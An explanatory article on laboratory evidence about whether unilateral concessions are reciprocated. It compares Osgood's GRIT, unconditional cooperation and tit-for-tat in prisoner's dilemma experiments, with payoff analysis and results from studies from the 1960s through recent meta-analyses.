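# Do Unilateral Concessions Get Reciprocated? Laboratory Evidence on GRIT, Tit-for-Tat and Unconditional Cooperation

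## What is a graduated concession strategy, and how can a laboratory test it?

In a graduated concession strategy, one side tries to wind down a conflict by making a series of small cooperative moves, without waiting for an agreement, and inviting the other side to reciprocate. The best-known version is GRIT, short for Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension reduction. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it as a way out of the Cold War arms race, first in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and then in the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Psychologists began testing the idea in the laboratory in the 1960s, mostly with students who played simple games for small sums of money, to find out whether people return a voluntary concession or take advantage of it.

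### Osgood's proposal

Osgood started from a stalemate between two armed rivals. Both would be safer if both disarmed, but whichever disarmed first risked ending up weaker than an opponent that had not. In an account of Osgood's book, the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) described the result as a waiting game in which each nation does nothing and tries to force concessions from the other.

Osgood thought negotiation was unpromising because of what each side believed about the other. In a talk at Harvard in October 1961, he argued that every belligerent step provoked another and confirmed each side's picture of its enemy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). But he saw some hope that if the two powers copied each other's moves so readily, they might copy peaceful ones. He therefore wanted peaceful initiatives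 that the other side could imitate. For instance, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or rebuild its early warning system to work in both directions, which would show that it did not intend to strike first.

Both superpowers had in fact made gestures of this sort already, and little had come of them. *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), an article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, blamed the way they had gone about it. The gestures did not belong to any sustained policy, nobody announced them beforehand, and nobody spelled out what an answer might look like. GRIT is largely a list of remedies for these faults. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules, with reasons. The core of them, in roughly the order in which a government would have to act on them, is this:

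1. Announce the intention. The government declares at the outset that it has changed its basic policy and means to reduce tension, and it announces each step some time before taking it. Osgood thought that threats and promises destroy each other's credibility, so a government could not mix the two.
2. Take small steps, unilaterally. A large and sudden first move might look like a loss of nerve and encourage the rival to press harder.
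3. Carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival has committed itself to anything, and keep going for a considerable period even if no answer comes.
4. Invite reciprocation without demanding it. A government that specifies exactly what it expects in return is implying a threat. Osgood also believed that nothing conciliates an opponent so much as the opponent's own voluntary act of reciprocating.
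5. Keep the capacity to retaliate, with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack and with conventional forces against a conventional one.
6. Enlarge the steps when the rival returns them. If the rival does not, continue with steps of about the same risk.

The remaining rules are that initiatives should range over different regions and kinds of activity, so that no single front grows weak, and that they should be easy for the other side to verify. Osgood did not deny that this was risky, but he wrote that the risk "comes in small packages".

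The list changed over the years. The rules that Clinton St. Quarterly quoted from the 1962 book include one missing from the 1983 version: until an initiative is announced, the opponent should be unable to predict where and when it will come. Bidgood, who studies nuclear arms control, notes that by 1980 Osgood put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator against a rival that defects. Experimenters testing "GRIT" therefore had some freedom in deciding what to test.

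GRIT is also easy to confuse with unilateral disarmament. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as the total and rapid dismantling of one side's forces, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. A unilateral initiative is much smaller, and the opponent can reciprocate with a comparable step. Horowitz had some sympathy for the strategy but saw little proof that such a rational policy could work on officials who behave irrationally under stress. An experiment can begin to test whether it works on anyone at all.

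### The prisoner's dilemma

To study an arms race in a laboratory, an experimenter needs a task in which two people face the same temptation and the same fear. Deutsch, a psychologist who was running such experiments by 1958, pointed to the hydrogen bomb: each superpower was tempted to get ahead and afraid of falling behind, and by acting on these motives both became less secure. The prisoner's dilemma captures this pattern. Two players choose at the same time, and without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, a study from the mid-1960s, give the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

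| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 20, 20 | −20, 40 |
| Player defects | 40, −20 | 0, 0 |

The four numbers have conventional names. T, the temptation, is what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator (40). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (20), P is the punishment for mutual defection (0), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (−20). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 40 instead of 20 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −20 if the other defects. But if both defect, they earn nothing, while two cooperators earn 20 each. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player then averages only 10 a round.

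The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Pilisuk and colleagues observe that if each player lost 25 when both defected, instead of losing nothing, the game would become "chicken", in which a player does better by cooperating alone than when both defect. Someone who cooperates in chicken may only be trying to avoid the worst outcome, so results from the two games should be interpreted separately.

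In this form of the game, a player can't take a small step, only cooperate completely or not at all. Pilisuk and colleagues therefore built a version that allowed degrees of cooperation. Each player had a board of 20 squares, with a poker chip on each, white side up. On every play, the player could turn over any number of chips, from none to all 20, to show the blue side. Half of the 64 pairs played with plain chips. For the other half, each board represented a country, and the chips had pictures of missiles on the white side and factories on the blue side, so turning a chip over represented disarming.

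Each player earned one unit for every blue chip on his own board. If the boards differed, the player with fewer blue chips gained twice the difference, and the player with more lost twice the difference. A player who converts *a* chips against a rival's *b* therefore earns *a* + 2(*b* − *a*), which comes to 2*b* − *a*. Every chip a player turns over costs him one unit and gives the rival two. Some cases:

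| Player converts | Rival converts | Player earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | −20 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The extreme cases reproduce the matrix above. A player who converts 4 chips and gets no answer loses 4 units, and the rival gains 8. If the rival answers in full, each gains 4. A player who converts everything and gets no answer loses 20, and the rival gains 40. The initiator breaks even if the rival converts half as many chips.

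A small step limits the loss but shrinks the gain in the same proportion. Its main advantage is that a player can find out what sort of rival he faces while risking little. Suppose two plays remain, and the rival either matches whatever the player announces or never converts a chip. A player who opens with 4 chips loses 4 units to the stubborn rival and then stops. With the matching rival he earns 4, then 20 more by converting everything on the last play. This opening gains on average if the chance of a matching rival is better than one in seven. A player who opens with all 20 chips stands to lose 20 or earn 40 over the two plays, so he needs a chance better than one in three. Against a matching rival, however, the small opening earns only 24 units instead of 40.

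Two of Osgood's rules look riskier under these payoffs. He wanted the initiator to continue even if the other side did not reciprocate, but an initiator loses as much from five unreciprocated steps of 4 chips as from converting all 20 at once. He also wanted the steps to grow, which increases the temptation to cheat. If both players are converting 4 chips, either could gain 4 units by converting none, and the gain rises to 20 units if both are converting 20. Bidgood cites a similar objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT does not ensure that a rival who was trustworthy over small matters will remain so when the stakes rise.

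### The programmed opponent

In the 20-chip game both players were real subjects, and 43 of the 64 pairs ended in lock-in, a long run of mutual cooperation or mutual defection from which a pair rarely departs. Pilisuk and colleagues judged this by the last five of 55 plays. A pair had locked into cooperation if each player converted at least 15 chips every time and at least 17 on average. It had locked into defection if neither player ever converted more than 5 and both averaged fewer than 3.

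Lock-in makes free play hard to interpret. When two people end up cooperating, one may have drawn the other in, or both may have been willing from the start. Pilisuk and colleagues described gestures of cooperation as both causes and effects of how a game goes, and suggested that "stooges or a false feedback procedure" would be needed to tell these apart. False feedback was easy to arrange because their subjects sat in separate booths and learned of each other's choices from notes that the experimenter handed them. An experimenter could control one side of the game by making up the choices reported in the notes.

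Experimenters can test a strategy with a programmed opponent, a fixed sequence or rule that the subject believes to be another person's choices. In a typical study, *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 trials of a prisoner's dilemma against what they took to be one other person. Each faced one of four programs: GRIT, tit-for-tat, a competitive program that made deceitful announcements, or a control that cooperated half the time. The experimenters divided the trials into blocks of ten, and in the last block all four programs cooperated on every trial without announcing anything. Such studies usually measure the share of trials on which the subject cooperates. Comparing this share from block to block shows whether a strategy takes effect early or late, and a final block that is the same for everyone shows whether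 the effect outlasts the treatment.

Three strategies matter most here. Unconditional cooperation means cooperating on every move whatever the subject does; early papers call it a pacifist strategy. Tit-for-tat, or matching, cooperates first and then copies the subject's previous move. GRIT in the laboratory begins with a general announcement that the player intends to reduce conflict. The program then announces particular moves and makes them as announced. In Lindskold and Collins's version, it also retaliates to some extent when the subject exploits it by defecting while expecting it to cooperate.

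These programs give a selfish subject very different incentives. Over 30 trials with the payoffs above, constant defection earns 1,200 units against unconditional cooperation, and constant cooperation earns 600. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation still earns 600, but constant defection earns only 40, all of it on the first trial. A subject who knew the program and cared only about money would always defect against unconditional cooperation, but would cooperate with tit-for-tat until the last trial and then defect. Against GRIT, the most profitable strategy depends on how often the program retaliates. Subjects do not know the program, so they have to work out from the moves and messages what kind of person they are dealing with.

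When subjects are randomly assigned to programs, a difference in cooperation between groups is evidence about the programs rather than about who happened to meet whom. Experimenters can also test the parts of a strategy, for example by running GRIT without its opening statement or by keeping the announcements but making them false. The control that cooperates half the time shows how subjects respond to cooperation that does not depend on their own behaviour.

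Laboratory games do not capture all of Osgood's rules. In the two-choice game no step is smaller than another, so it can test announcement, reliability and retaliation but not graduation. Other rules hold automatically. The subject learns exactly what the opponent did, so verification is guaranteed, and a player who has just lost 20 units can still defect on the next trial, so nobody can lose the capacity to retaliate. Osgood's distinction between a rival that merely fails to answer a concession and one that attacks also disappears. In a prisoner's dilemma, a subject who does not cooperate automatically profits from an opponent who does, and the experimenter has to decide when the program should tolerate this and when it should retaliate. These differences are much of the reason for doubting that the results apply to governments.

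The rate of cooperation is also a crude measure. It counts a defection the same way whether the subject acts out of greed for the 40 or fear of the −20, though a concession should tempt the greedy subject and reassure the fearful one. Trials in a sequence also depend on one another, so a subject who settles into defection early will produce 25 defections that reflect little more than a single decision.

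Deception adds another difficulty, because the design works only if subjects believe they are playing with another person. Those who suspect a program may play against the experimenter or treat the game as a puzzle. Suspicion probably falls most heavily on unconditional cooperation, because a person who copies one's last move is believable, whereas one who keeps cooperating after twenty defections in a row is strange. If so, some of what looks like exploitation of a trusting person may come from subjects who realized they were playing a program.

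The stakes were also very small. Pilisuk and colleagues paid a fifth of a cent per unit, so a player who disarmed completely and got no response lost four cents, and a pair that cooperated fully on all 55 plays took home $2.20 each. With so little money at risk, players may have been more willing to trust their partners, but also more willing to betray them. One subject, an active advocate of disarmament, kept rearming at his partner's expense and explained afterwards that he felt he ought to disarm but could not resist the challenge of the game. Small stakes probably make some people more cooperative and others less.

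Cooperation rates from different laboratories should be compared cautiously because procedure affects them. By 1960 the published results on the prisoner's dilemma already contradicted one another, and Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, traced the disagreement to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. A figure such as 60 per cent cooperation therefore means little by itself. Experiments provide safer evidence when the same experimenter tests two or more strategies on similar subjects, with the same payoffs and instructions.

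## What happens when one side cooperates no matter what?

Unconditional cooperation is the purest form of concession, because the player who offers it asks for nothing in return and never withdraws it. People who recommend it hope the opponent will start cooperating too, either because he sees that he has nothing to fear or because he grows ashamed of taking advantage. But he may also notice that he can defect without penalty.

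The psychologist Leonard Solomon ran an early test in *The Influence of Some Types of Power Relationships and Game Strategies* (1960). His subjects played a prisoner's dilemma against a stooge, an assistant posing as another subject, who cooperated on every trial, defected on every trial, or matched what the subject did. Keiffer and Deutsch report in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* that matching produced the most cooperation and that neither fixed strategy produced much. Matching also earned the stooge the most favourable opinions, even though the stooge who always cooperated never cost subjects any money.

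Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, studied the question in bargaining rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Keiffer and Deutsch cite this study, along with Solomon's and several of Deutsch's own, as evidence that people exploit an unconditionally cooperative opponent when they are out for themselves or want to win. Experimenters often created the self-interest by telling subjects to make as much money as they could, so subjects who then took the pacifist's money were following instructions.

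### One game presented in six ways

In a 1967 report, Keiffer and Deutsch asked whether any strategy produces cooperation regardless of how the game is presented. They recruited 192 men and women, aged 18 to 55, at Teachers College, Columbia University, and through the American actors' union. In the basic game, players who both cooperated earned 10 cents each, and those who both defected lost 10 cents each. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 cents and the cooperator lost 20 cents.

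Two of the other versions changed the number of people. One had three players, and the other had two teams of three, each of which had to agree on every choice. The remaining versions changed only the description of the payoffs. Following an idea of the psychologist Dean Pruitt, Keiffer and Deutsch "decomposed" the game, so that a player saw what each choice would give to himself and what it would give to the other person:

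| Version | Cooperating gives self | Cooperating gives other | Defecting gives self | Defecting gives other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0 | +10 | +10 | −20 |
| Sacrifice | −10 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| Harm | +10 | 0 | +20 | −30 |

The three versions are named for what their descriptions emphasize, but all have the same payoffs as the basic game. In the harm version, for instance, two cooperators each take 10 and receive nothing from the other, so each ends with 10. If only one defects, he takes 20 and receives nothing, while the cooperator takes 10 and loses 30, ending with −20. If both defect, each takes 20 and loses 30, ending with −10.

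Each subject or team played against three programs: unconditional cooperation, matching and constant defection. Over 30 trials, a subject who always defected would earn $6 from the unconditional cooperator, twice what he would earn by always cooperating. He would lose $2.70 by always defecting against the matching program.

The original plan had every subject play 120 trials: 30 against each program and 30 against a real person, in varying order. The experimenters told subjects that they would face somebody new each time, and hoped that this would keep one run from affecting the next. It did not, so Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 trials. That left just six subjects, or six teams, for each combination of program and version. These are the average numbers of cooperative choices out of 30:

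| Version | Program always cooperates | Program matches | Program always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, two players | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Three players | 16.0 | 17.8 | 9.6 |
| Two teams | 10.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Gift | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Sacrifice | 8.5 | 17.2 | 10.0 |
| Harm | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

In every version except the harm version, subjects cooperated more with the matching program than with the one that always cooperated. In the gift and sacrifice versions, they cooperated less with the program that always cooperated than with the one that always defected.

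Subjects also wrote down, before each choice, what they expected the other player to do. This let Keiffer and Deutsch distinguish defection out of greed from defection out of fear, which they could not do from the cooperation rate alone. They calculated how often subjects defected when expecting cooperation. This exploitation was most frequent against the unconditional cooperator and least frequent against the matching program, except in the harm version, where the order was reversed. So most of these subjects understood that the unconditional cooperator was safe to trust, and many of them used that knowledge to take more money.

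With only six subjects in each cell, the averages are very uncertain. In the basic game, the matching program's lead of 4.5 choices is about the same size as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Across the five versions in the main analysis, which left out the three-player game, matching averaged 16.3 cooperative choices and unconditional cooperation 13.6. Chance could explain that gap too. Leaving out the harm version widens the gap to 6.5 choices and makes it much harder to attribute to chance, but nobody planned that exclusion beforehand. The experiment more firmly supports the conclusions that constant defection draws the least cooperation overall and that the effect of a strategy depends on how people see the payoffs.

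Exploitation also has to be judged against what people do without a pacifist. In the basic game, real subjects playing each other cooperated on only 11.8 of 30 trials, while those facing the unconditional cooperator did so on 17.2. In the gift version, real pairs cooperated more, on 10.3 trials compared with 5.7 for subjects facing the unconditional cooperator. Keiffer and Deutsch left the real pairs out of their statistical tests because partners influence each other's choices. Still, the figures for the basic game suggest that unconditional cooperation can raise the other side's cooperation and yet be a poor bargain for the person who offers it.

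Individual subjects also differed enormously. In the basic game, one cooperated with the unconditional cooperator on a single trial and another on all 30. Keiffer and Deutsch argue that this strategy rewards whatever the subject happens to do first. A subject who starts by cooperating earns 10 cents each time, and one who starts by defecting earns 20, so both are satisfied to continue. Under matching, both learn that cooperation pays and that defection soon stops paying. But this can't fully explain why the teams cooperated with the unconditional cooperator on 3 of the first 5 trials and on only 1 of the last 5. Perhaps they needed time to discover that defecting had no consequences, or to persuade a reluctant member.

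In the harm version, the six subjects who met the unconditional cooperator cooperated 17, 21, 29, 30, 30 and 30 times out of 30. Half of them never defected, although this meant giving up $3 each. Keiffer and Deutsch thought the description made defection look shameful, since a defector took 20 cents and fined the other player 30 instead of taking 10 and leaving the other alone. Most subjects started by cooperating, and in this account the program's steady cooperation confirmed that decent people played this way. A subject who defected against the matching program, by contrast, soon saw it defect too and might conclude that greed was acceptable. Keiffer and Deutsch admitted that they had no data to support this explanation. If they are right, a concession works better when the other side can plainly see that exploiting it would do harm.

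### Answering an attack without rewarding or returning it

In a two-choice game, the pacifist can stop rewarding a defector only by defecting himself, which also costs the defector money. In Keiffer and Deutsch's game, an exploiter who had been earning 20 cents a trial would start losing 10. The exploiter can't tell whether the pacifist is protecting himself or taking revenge.

Deutsch, Epstein, Canavan and Gumpert (1967), in *Strategies of Inducing Cooperation*, used a game with more kinds of moves. A player could help the other at his own expense, cooperate, look after his own interests, defend himself or attack. An accomplice of the experimenters played one side, and Deutsch (1966), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, sets out the strategies that the accomplice followed:

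- *Turn the other cheek*: he answered attacks and threats by doing something that rewarded the subject, and cooperated the rest of the time.
- *Nonpunitive*: he defended himself against attacks and threats but made none of his own. Otherwise he reciprocated whatever the subject did.
- *Deterrent*: he made a threat after any uncooperative act and counterattacked when the subject attacked. He answered cooperation with cooperation.
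- *Reformed sinner*: he threatened and attacked for 15 trials, then dramatically disarmed on the 16th. From there he either turned the other cheek or followed the nonpunitive strategy.

The nonpunitive strategy drew the most cooperation. Deutsch's explanation was that subjects could profit by attacking an accomplice who turned the other cheek. When the accomplice counterattacked, subjects could regard their own aggression as self-defence, which gave them a reason to go on fighting. Against the nonpunitive accomplice, they gained nothing by attacking and had nothing to avenge, but they still benefited from cooperating.

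An initiator can avoid exploitation without punishing if he can defend himself without harming the attacker, an option that Solomon's experiment did not seem to offer. Osgood's proposal, by contrast, relies on keeping the capacity to retaliate. Deutsch's result suggests that threatening retaliation can itself provoke hostility, although a retaliatory force that its owner hardly mentions may provoke less than the deterrent strategy's open threats.

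The study was aimed at people who did not cooperate persistently from the start. A subject who never attacked or threatened anybody did not find out how the accomplice would respond, and the experimenters had to discard many subjects for this reason. The ranking of the strategies therefore applies mainly to the more difficult opponents, who matter most to someone thinking of disarming first, and less to people who would have cooperated anyway.

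Deutsch (1967) explained in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* why he was not satisfied with the first experiment. It had too many discarded subjects and an uneven distribution of men and women among the strategies, and it had not tried the deterrent strategy after a hostile opening. The results also matched the investigators' expectations so closely that he wanted to rule out unconscious influence on the subjects. His group therefore automated the procedure and nearly eliminated contact between experimenter and subject. Men and women reacted in much the same way in the second experiment, and the results were very similar to those of the first, except that turning the other cheek after a hostile opening was rather less effective.

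That exception matters because states that consider a concession usually have a history of hostility, which makes them more like the reformed sinner than like a player who is gentle from the first move. In theory such a history could help, since an opponent who has already shown that he can fight seems to cooperate by choice rather than out of weakness. Harford and Solomon (1967) tested a similar idea in *"Reformed Sinner" and "Lapsed Saint" Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, and found that an opponent who switched from defection to cooperation drew more cooperation than one who did the reverse. A change of course can therefore succeed despite a hostile past, but the second Deutsch experiment suggests that a reformed sinner should not count on his past to protect him if he then rewards every attack.

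### What separates exploitation from conversion

Defenders of pacifism could reply that these experiments left out most of what pacifists rely on. Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects sat in separate rooms, never met the person they were exploiting and did not have to explain themselves to anyone. Practitioners of nonviolence try to be seen, make their intentions known and appeal to onlookers. In *Pacifist bargaining tactics*, Meeker and Shure (1969) therefore examined how outsiders influenced the bargaining.

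Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, tested eight influences on how subjects treated a pacifist. Together they accounted for more than half of the variation in the subjects' behaviour. Violence and exploitation were lowest when there was little human distance between the subject and the pacifist, when the subject was well informed about the pacifist's intentions, when he had to justify his conduct afterwards, and when a non-neutral third party was present. A pacifist strategy may therefore succeed with an opponent who knows the pacifist and must justify his own conduct, even if it fails with an anonymous one.

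The two strongest influences were the opponent's image of the pacifist and demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess how the experimenter wants them to behave. The second influence casts doubt on evidence both for and against pacifism. If subjects exploited pacifists because they thought the experiment called for it, the earlier studies exaggerated how badly pacifism works. But subjects may also have held back because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, which would make the successes equally doubtful. Less exploitation also doesn't always mean that the pacifist has won the opponent over. Women in Reychler's experiment were no less violent than men but were more likely to let the game end in stalemate, which reduced both their own winnings and the pacifist's.

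Closeness between the players does not always help. In an experiment by Yakov Epstein that Deutsch describes, 60 subjects could either earn 20 cents or give up the money to spare another person an electric shock. The other person, who was fictitious, sent word that he would always cooperate and asked the subject to do the same. Epstein led some subjects to like this person, by making his opinions similar to theirs, and others to dislike him. He also told half of the subjects that they would hear a loud, unpleasant tone if they refused to help.

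Without the threat of the tone, subjects who liked their partner spared him 4.8 times on average, and those who disliked him spared him 11.5 times. With the threat, those who liked him spared him more often, 10.0 times against 6.6. Epstein had not predicted this. He suggested afterwards that subjects thought the likeable partner was intelligent, and kept choosing the money in the hope that he would agree to take turns earning it. When he went on cooperating, Epstein argued, those who faced no punishment justified themselves by thinking less of him. They did rate his intelligence lower at the end than at the start. The explanation is speculative, but it suggests that a partner who cooperates unconditionally risks seeming stupid rather than good to a player who is looking for a response to his moves.

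The opponent's motives also matter. Kuhlman and Marshello (1975), in *Individual Differences in Game Motivation as Moderators of Preprogrammed Strategy Effects in Prisoner's Dilemma*, sorted subjects by their motives. Those who cared about the other player's earnings as well as their own cooperated more with an opponent who always cooperated than with one who matched them. Those who cared only about their own earnings cooperated most with an opponent who matched them. Competitive subjects, who wanted to finish ahead, had little interest in mutual cooperation, and matching did not change that. Unconditional cooperation therefore works best on people who are already inclined to cooperate. A player who uses it without knowing his opponent's motives runs the greatest risk with the kind of opponent Osgood worried about.

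The first few moves matter too, because exploitation tends to continue once it has begun. In Deutsch's trial-by-trial analysis of another set of prisoner's dilemma games, subjects cooperated 77 per cent of the time when both players had just cooperated and they expected the other player to do so again. They cooperated 45 per cent of the time when they had just exploited a cooperator and expected more cooperation. Part of this gap must arise because people who exploit others in the first place are less inclined to cooperate. But it also fits Keiffer and Deutsch's suggestion that an unconditional cooperator strengthens whatever habit the opponent starts with. Unconditional cooperation is more likely to be returned if something else, such as the framing of the choice, leads the opponent to cooperate at the start.

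In larger groups, an unconditional cooperator has another way to succeed. In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) studied people who contribute to a shared pool in every round, whatever the other members do. Some participants did this without prompting, and others contributed more when their group included such a person. The consistent contributors did not seem to lose by it and often came out ahead. Weber and Murnighan attributed this to the example they set, which led the other members to infer that cooperation was normal in their group.

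Unconditional cooperation is easier in a group than in a pair because the cooperator doesn't need everyone else to join him. Suppose four people can each put one unit into a pool, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally. Every contribution then returns half a unit to each member. Someone who contributes alone loses half a unit a round. He breaks even if one other person contributes and gains half a unit if two do, even if the fourth never contributes. In a two-player game, he can recover his loss only by getting his only opponent to cooperate.

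## Does matching the other side's moves work better?

Matching the other side's moves drew more cooperation than unconditional cooperation did in Solomon's experiment and in most versions of Keiffer and Deutsch's game, presumably because a matcher stops cooperating with anyone who exploits him. But the threat to stop cooperating has little effect if there may be no next round, and a strict matcher punishes accidents and attacks alike.

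### When it pays to cooperate with a matcher

The payoffs are again T = 40, R = 20, P = 0 and S = −20. If after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9.

Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout, and each expects to earn 20/(1 − δ). If one of them always defects instead, he earns 40 in the first round and nothing afterwards. He has no reason to do this as long as

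20/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, or δ ≥ 1/2.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A player might instead defect once, accept the punishment and then defect again, earning 40 and −20 in turn. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), gives a theorem that covers this case with the further condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which also comes to 1/2 with these payoffs. When δ is above 1/2, two matchers are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

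This calculation assumes that each player knows the other is a matcher. Someone who is thinking of making a concession usually does not know that. Suppose he thinks the rival is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to defect every time, and he is choosing between the same two strategies. His expected earnings over the whole game are:

| | Rival matches | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player matches | 20/(1 − δ) | −20 |
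| Player always defects | 40 | 0 |

Matching has the higher average payoff if 20/(1 − δ) − 20 ≥ 40, which requires δ ≥ 2/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S). Economists call cooperation "risk-dominant" when δ is above this level. The risk threshold for this game is therefore 2/3, compared with an equilibrium threshold of 1/2.

The sucker's payoff, S, affects the risk threshold but not the equilibrium threshold. If a lone cooperator lost 160 units instead of 20, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 1/2, but the risk threshold would rise to 0.9. The risk threshold therefore reflects the fear that stops people from making the first concession. With the original payoffs, matching beats constant defection if the chance that the rival is a matcher is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is one in three when δ is 3/4 and one in nine when δ is 0.9.

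### What people do on either side of the thresholds

The first experiments to end games at random found only a weak effect. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan had subjects play a single game against a program. As the continuation probability rose from 0.105 to 0.895, first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent. Later experimenters let people play many games, each with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 of these studies, with 2,415 subjects. The percentages who cooperated in the first round were:

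| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the equilibrium threshold | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Above the equilibrium threshold | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Below the risk threshold | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Above the risk threshold | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Experience explains much of the difference from the early results. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same increase in the continuation probability would raise cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in a fifteenth. People seem to need practice to learn the value of future rounds. But in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was not an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as people played more repeated games.

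Between the two thresholds, experienced subjects cooperate about as rarely as people who play only once, even though cooperation could sustain itself there between players who trusted each other. Many subjects still defect just above the risk threshold. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) plots results from an earlier review and shows first-round cooperation rising with the distance above the risk threshold. The sucker's payoff matters as the theory predicts. Very few people cooperated in one of the pooled treatments, where cooperating alone brought the equivalent of a 160-unit loss and the continuation probability was 3/4, well above the treatment's equilibrium threshold but below its risk threshold.

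Most of these subjects were playing each other, so the figures measure how often strangers manage to start cooperating, which isn't quite the same as how much cooperation a committed matcher can get from an opponent. But Dal Bó and Fréchette also report estimates of the strategies people used. Most followed one of three: constant defection, tit-for-tat, or "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects once and never cooperates again. Unconditional cooperation was rare. In the 2011 experiment, an estimated 91 per cent always defected when the temptation was high and δ was 1/2. When the temptation was low and δ was 3/4, almost nobody always defected, and an estimated 55 per cent played tit-for-tat. A player deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger therefore faces a choice much like the one in the table of expected earnings.

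In theory, players who know which round is last should never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do learn to defect early when a game lasts only two or four rounds. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reports that in longer games people usually cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. They cooperate even more if they know that some of their opponents may be computers playing tit-for-tat, because that possibility gives a selfish player a reason to keep cooperating.

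### How reliably and how quickly a player must match

Outside the laboratory, a player may answer some moves late or not at all. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman asked how reliably a player has to copy the other side's moves to draw cooperation. They found hardly anything about this in Stuart Oskamp's comprehensive 1971 review of programmed strategies. The few experiments they knew of had compared extremes, such as copying every move with copying half of them, and in those, more reliable copying drew more cooperation.

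Pool and Grofman had 41 young West Germans play three games of 100 rounds against a computer. The payoffs were 8 pfennigs for exploiting, 5 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. The computer copied the subject's last move with probability 5/8 or 7/8, and otherwise did the opposite. With these payoffs, the dividing line is 11/16:

| Chance of copying | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | Actual cooperation |
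|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 2 per round | 3 per round | 30% |
| 7/8 | 4 per round | 1 per round | 49% |

Of the 41 subjects, 35 cooperated more with the more reliable computer. When its reliability changed between the first and second games, average cooperation rose or fell with it. But people defected about half the time even against the 7/8 matcher, although each defection cost them 3 pfennigs on average. Subjects who received a hint that the computer's moves might depend on their own cooperated more, but they also did so against the unreliable matcher, where cooperating lost them money. People respond to matching in the right direction, but much less sharply than a player trying to maximize earnings would.

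Delay weakens matching in a similar way. With the payoffs 40, 20, 0 and −20, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 20 whatever the rival does, and the rival's cooperation raises it by 40. If the rival reciprocates *k* rounds later, cooperating is worthwhile only if 40δ^*k* ≥ 20, where δ is the probability that the game continues after each round. The minimum δ is 0.50 if the rival responds in the next round, 0.71 if the response comes after two rounds and 0.79 after three. The psychologist Samuel Komorita and colleagues found that experimental subjects cooperated less when their partner was slow to reciprocate.

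### The computer tournaments

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two tournaments that Axelrod reported in 1980. The contestants were computer programs, not people. Fourteen game theorists entered programs in the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against itself and against a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which had 62 entries and whose games ended at random so that nobody could plan for the last round.

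Tit-for-tat can tie with an opponent but never outscore one, because it defects only after the other player has defected. It did well because it earned the reward for mutual cooperation with so many different partners. Rumble, Willcox and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Reciprocity*, attribute its success to four qualities: it starts by cooperating, retaliates at once, forgives after one punishment and is easy to understand.

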